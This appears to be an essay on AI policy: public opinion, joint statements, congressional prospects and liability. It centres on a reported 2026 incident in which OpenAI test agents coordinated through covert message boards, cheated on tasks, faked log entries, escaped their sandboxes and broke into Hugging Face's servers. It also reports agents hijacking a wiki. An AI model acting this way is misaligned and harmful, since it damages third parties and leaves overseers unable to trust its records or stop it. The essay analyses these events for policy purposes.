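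Some worry about AI is probably counted in other categories. Someone who expects a machine to take her job might answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills might answer "the cost of living". But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2%. Many more people worry about losing their jobs to technology than would name it first. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

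Low salience limits what a majority can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want AI safety rules and 20,000 don't, but only 1% of each group will change their vote over the issue. A legislator who opposes the rules loses 800 votes and gains 200, a net loss of 600. If the industry's money can win her 1,000 other votes, she still comes out 400 votes ahead by opposing the rules. This may help explain why companies could weaken the California and New York bills even though the public wanted regulation.

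The midterm elections are harder to interpret. In the Gallup figures in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), voters' top priorities are the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit that concentrates on AI risk, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash that gave Democrats control of Congress. That is possible if AI made people angrier about prices or the president, but the Gallup figures give little support for it.

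### What people signed

Experts and public figures have shown what they agree on by signing joint statements. The shortest, the extinction statement of May 2023, has 22 words and calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 has 30 words, the red-lines appeal of September 2025 has about 200, and the March 2023 letter asking for a pause has about 600.

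| Text | Demand | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Red-lines appeal, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations |
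| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Pacing | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies |

Shorter texts didn't collect more names, but the totals aren't comparable. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, while the organisers of the extinction statement wanted notable people and the employees' letter was for employees.

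The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement but not the superintelligence statement. The second statement was only eight words longer, but it would have forbidden something their companies were trying to build.

Signing the extinction statement also did little to predict support for a particular law. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, but in 2024 Hinton and Bengio backed California's SB 1047 while OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Although they agreed on a priority, the signatories disagreed about audits, liability and who should have the power to stop a release.

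*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) made this point on the day the statement appeared. It argued that if the executives thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once, and that if they thought the danger was further off, other harms were more urgent. A position in between is reasonable, because a danger ten years away may need a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate. But the statement let each signatory choose a position, which is partly why so many different people could sign it.

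The later texts are more specific. The red-lines appeal sets a deadline and calls for enforcement, but it lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and leaves governments to decide where to draw the lines. The superintelligence statement names an activity to ban but doesn't explain how inspectors would detect it. Each signature on the employees' letter may count for more, since slower development could cost the signatories money.

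### One demand or a shared list

"Big tent" can mean a coalition with many kinds of members or one with many demands. *Keep the Coalition Large* recommends the first without the second. Its best argument is that each extra demand gives somebody a reason to leave. The superintelligence statement is a good example, since Bannon and left-wing activists could hardly have agreed on a platform covering labour law and content moderation.

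Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University prefer a short list of shared demands. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argue that "doomers", who fear extinction, and "ethicists", who work on present harms, weaken each other while technology companies lobby against both. They look for policies that each camp can support for its own reasons:

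- more AI expertise in government;
- better methods of measuring what AI systems can do;
- audits by independent outsiders;
- a public system for tracking incidents;
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management;
- clear rules on who pays for damage.

Doomers and ethicists can support the same measure for different reasons. An incident database, for instance, could record both a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and a model that broke out of a test. This kind of agreement has had some success. The California and New York laws kept disclosure and incident reports but lost outside audits, which both camps also supported. A coalition of the two may be strong enough to pass only the less burdensome measures.

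Doomers' more basic complaint is that almost everything on the list produces information. If an audit finds that a model is dangerous, somebody still needs the authority to stop it, and the camps would start to disagree again over that authority. Arnold and Toner could answer that nobody will grant it without good evidence, and that they never offered their list as a complete programme.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the people who predict extinction are mostly sincere but wrong, and that their warnings harm AI safety. They accept that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, including AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks that could take down much of the internet. They think these dangers are reason enough to act, and that treating them as problems of controlling superintelligence leads policymakers to the wrong remedies. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan similarly argued in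 2023 that a "rogue human" using AI would be a more likely and earlier danger than a rogue AI.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor uses their own example of pandemic preparation. Since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for the next pandemic, and governments ignored most of the advice. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Sober warnings about well-understood dangers have failed repeatedly, so campaigners have some reason to try alarming ones. 80,000 Hours believes that Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hacks did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. If it is right, the alarm may have helped win votes for measures that Narayanan and Kapoor would also find useful.

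They can still answer that attention doesn't guarantee good policy. A frightened legislature might ban superintelligence and leave hospitals' computers as easy to attack as before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle this, because their participants weren't writing laws.

### What the new Congress could pass

According to 80,000 Hours, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supports an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60. However, President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican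 representatives would have to join them.

80,000 Hours thinks strong rules could probably get 60 votes but not 67, though some narrower measures might do better. It expects majorities in both parties to support making companies protect their models from Chinese theft and tightening controls on chip exports. It is less sure about protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. These measures are all means to an end, and a legislator could vote for most of them out of fear of China, distrust of technology companies or fear of extinction.

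Congress can also work around the veto. It could put money for CAISSI, the federal body that 80,000 Hours expects to regulate AI, into a defence or spending bill that the president can't easily refuse. Senators could hold up nominees, and both chambers could make company staff testify under oath. But 80,000 Hours considers these measures inadequate because it wants to slow the race while AI systems are still at about human level, and it doesn't yet see a supermajority for that.

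It predicts that only another shock, at least as alarming as the last ones, would produce such a majority. Legislators who know little about AI would then need a simple message, and better-informed groups would rally around "ban superintelligence". The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests how voters might respond. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 45 points, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 46. The slogan could therefore do very well if the president refuses any binding rules, but badly if the president offers to sign a law on testing.

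## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about each goal

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Congress did not kill or injure anyone. A law that covers only deaths would not have applied to it, while a ban on large training runs might have prevented it. A few incidents can show which harms a policy based on each goal would address, and how early, but they can't prove that a goal is the right one.

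### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent, a system that carries out actions by itself, had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access, and intended each agent to work alone.

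*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety, and OpenAI let them investigate at its offices for six days. They found that agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8 one of these agents began leaving messages for other agents in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

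Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked together to fool it. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

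The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to join, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents crash the software service, then rebuilds the service |
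| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

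OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on August 26. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had achieved things together that none could have alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents had also learned to fake entries in the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained fakes, although all the ones the investigators found were small tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

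OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames the incident on both the models and the company's precautions. Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on a task, even a hopeless one. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company quarantined the model that led the attack and delayed some training.

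Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three companies' systems since April, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). OpenAI's agents also took over an abandoned German wiki in the spring and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another. They made roughly 18,000 posts, and outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. There is no sign that anyone died in these incidents.

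### The same attack under four policies

The table shows what four kinds of policy would have required in the Hugging Face case.

| Policy | Before the attack | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that applies only to mass deaths | Nothing, unless someone judged that the models could cause them | Nothing | Nothing, as nobody died |
| Testing and reporting | Outside checks on the company's tests and safeguards | A warning to the authorities, once somebody noticed | A full report and perhaps an investigation |
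| Ban on training above a set size | Not training the main model at all | Nothing further | A penalty for the training run, whatever the damage |
| Liability | No specific precautions, but a financial reason to take some | A financial reason to limit the damage | Payment for the damage |

The rule about mass deaths does worst, mostly because of its trigger. A government that cares only about mass deaths could still require companies to report every AI system that breaks out of a test, because the next one might reach a hospital. It would then be using such incidents as a proxy for the harm it wants to prevent.

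It is less clear whether the agents formed a loose system. They were certainly acting outside OpenAI's direction. OpenAI could have ended their runs at any time, and it began to do so on July 19, but for 11 days its security staff didn't know there was anything to stop. A sensible definition would count this as being unable to stop them, because the ability to end a run doesn't protect victims if nobody knows to use it.

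For the same reason, a practice shutdown might have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI could have passed one on July 9 while the message board was filling up. Inspectors would learn more by staging a harmless breakout without warning and timing how long the staff took to notice.

Testing and reporting rules could have helped, but the existing ones had gaps. A California emergency-services official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the California, New York and Illinois laws require actual harm, and they thought the fourth, deception that materially raises catastrophic risk, would be hard to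 show.

The August reports make it somewhat easier because they describe agents faking records, which is better evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had. OpenAI itself also wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". But a lawyer for the company could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not their developer. The law also exempts some tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as exempt, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

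The EU's broader law has a different gap. Its reporting duties for the most capable models begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack. Covering more kinds of harm therefore wouldn't have helped by itself. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, accounted for about 5% of the agents.)

A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery would hardly have sped up disclosure in July, because OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the attack. It would have been more useful in May, when a report from the team that saw the earlier message board could have alerted a regulator more than six weeks before the break-in. Arnold and Llerena want this kind of report, on unexpected abilities and failed safeguards, before anyone is harmed.

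State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill would at least have required a yearly outside audit. A good auditor might have asked why OpenAI monitored much of its training but not these tests, though an audit in January could still have missed a problem that emerged in May.

A ban on training above 10²⁵ operations would very probably have prevented this attack, if it had taken effect early enough. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would almost certainly have exceeded the limit. But a ban on new models leaves existing ones in use, and Sol agents also copied private data from Hugging Face. The cheating also grew during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, so a limit that counted only the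 first stage could have missed it.

Supporters of a ban think a more capable group of agents could do something irreversible, and they propose the ban to prevent that rather than the theft of datasets. If they are right, the damage done in July is a poor measure of what a ban is worth, even though a ban looks absurdly out of proportion to that damage.

### What OpenAI might have owed

Liability is the only one of the four policies that depends mainly on what a victim chooses to do, and Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI didn't publicly commit to either.

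A lawsuit might have succeeded. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in. But an AI agent isn't legally an employee, so a victim may have to show that the company was careless. That doesn't necessarily require explaining how the model works. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

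Strict liability would remove the need to show carelessness. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as using dynamite. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro wants it to cover advanced AI too, though he acknowledges that this wouldn't settle worries about existential risk.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of strict liability meant to address those worries too. Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Nobody could collect damages after that. But Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, so he would make companies pay more the closer an incident came to it. The damages would be

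D = (M + H) × Fᴺ.

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, which makes even a harmless near miss expensive. N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm, and each one multiplies the damages by F, a number greater than 1. The table applies the eight conditions to the Hugging Face attack. Its judgements are debatable, and a court might reach different ones.

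| Condition | Did it contribute? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | No | The agents built tools but didn't retrain themselves |
| Agentic AI | Yes | They planned and acted for days without direction |
| Wide scope of tasks | Yes | They wrote software, searched for credentials and organised one another |
| Intentional deception | Probably | They attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scorer |
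| Negligent monitoring by the owner | Probably | OpenAI missed early signs and left its monitors off |
| Greatly changed values | Doubtful | Some put the group's work first, but most still wanted to beat the test |
| Fighting the owner for self-control | Doubtful | They broke out of their sandboxes, but in order to cheat |
| Stealing other people's property | Yes | They took credentials and private data |

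Five conditions seem to apply. Suppose the attack did $5 million of harm and a legislature had set M at $1 million and F at 2. OpenAI would owe (1 + 5) × 2⁵ = $192 million. If a court accepted only the three clearest conditions, the company would owe $48 million, and if the court accepted all except self-improvement, $768 million. Each disputed condition the court accepted would double the damages, so lawyers would have good reason to argue for months about whether an AI system's values had changed.

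Hanson justifies the multiplier partly by the harms that never lead to a penalty. A multiplier of 32 would be about right if a company were penalized for only one in every 32 such incidents. But the multiplier also gives companies a stronger reason to hide incidents. Much of the evidence in the table comes from OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI might have disclosed less if each admission could double the penalty.

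One political advantage of the formula is that Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky could bargain over M and F, though they disagree about nearly everything else in this area. Hanson is less worried about AI doom than many people and wanted a policy that would impose little burden if the danger is small. Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is enormous, said he could see the formula helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

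### Harms outside the narrow goals

The best-documented deaths connected with AI so far involve chatbots, not systems that escaped human control. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. The companies also agreed to settle with several other families.

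Character.AI was deliberately running the chatbot as a product and could have switched it off at any time, so a goal about AI systems escaping human control does not cover the boy's death. California's threshold does not cover it either, because it applies to each incident separately, however many there are.

A settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his death. Many people who are already suicidal talk to chatbots, so some will die after such conversations even if the chatbots have no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. Even a small effect, good or bad, could matter a great deal, and researchers could look for it using far more data than they have on loose systems.

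Hanson's formula would treat the two harms very differently. Suppose a court valued a chatbot-related death at $10 million and found only one of the eight conditions, negligent monitoring. With the same M and F as before, the company would owe (1 + 10) × 2 = $22 million, about a ninth of the bill for a break-in that hurt nobody. Hanson intended this, because he wanted the amount owed to rise with closeness to a takeover, but a parent might reasonably find it grotesque.

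A government with a narrow goal could still have a separate policy for chatbots, such as age limits or a duty to respond safely to people in distress. Ordinary liability law applied to the Character.AI case without any new rule about catastrophes, but only after the boy had died.

A goal measured only in deaths also leaves out the near-term harm Amodei fears most. In September 2026 he wrote that, within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents like those in July but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called it a worry and gave no probability.

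If the damage came to $300 billion and a government valued preventing a death at $10 million, the botnet would be as bad as 30,000 deaths. It would seem strange to ignore that harm because the victims lost money rather than their lives. The botnet would probably also kill people, since hospitals and emergency services depend on the internet, but investigators might need years to count the deaths.

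A threshold that includes money handles this better, but it depends on which losses the law counts. California's law counts $1 billion of *property* damage, while much of the cost of a botnet would be lost business. A court might have to decide whether a shop that couldn't take payments for a week had suffered property damage.

### Warning shot or ordinary security failure

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the attack matters even though it did little damage. The agents ignored limits they understood, recruited one another and tampered with records, and more capable agents could do the same things with far worse results. Amodei makes the same argument and thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

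Others think OpenAI failed to take well-known precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests. The Next Web reports that some security researchers also blamed OpenAI for not isolating the test properly. If these critics are right, better security would prevent most such incidents, and people can demand it without relying on a theory of superintelligence.

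OpenAI's own figures support this second reading quite strongly. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions. Its monitors were also good at spotting the behaviour when the company ran them afterwards.

But a hundredfold reduction may be less reassuring than it sounds when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If 1,200 agents would otherwise have misbehaved, 12 still would, and in July it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the credentials. The other agents would have been less willing to join, so the attack might well have failed, but nobody can tell from the published figures. The agents also used previously unknown flaws, and good practice can contain such flaws but not rule them out.

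The two readings overlap more than they seem to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Someone who expects a takeover and someone who sees sloppy engineering can both demand that companies monitor internal tests and report breakouts, but the first will still worry that future models will learn to hide their reasoning from the monitors.

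### How far to trust the evidence

The published record depends heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and the investigators agreed not to assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for improvement. The company could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

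The investigators had more than a thousand very long records and only six days, too little time to read them all, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't catch their own agents lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

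A company that looks carefully for incidents and publishes what it finds can also seem more dangerous than one that does neither. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

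None of the known break-ins caused mass casualties. Even if there had been 40 independent incidents, the true rate of mass casualties could still be as high as 7.5%, at 95% confidence. This calculation overstates what can be inferred from the data, because most of the incidents happened while companies were testing their models' hacking skills, which makes break-ins likely and deaths unlikely, and the agents in July were pursuing a test score. The record can't be used to estimate how often agents with control of a power grid or a laboratory would kill people.
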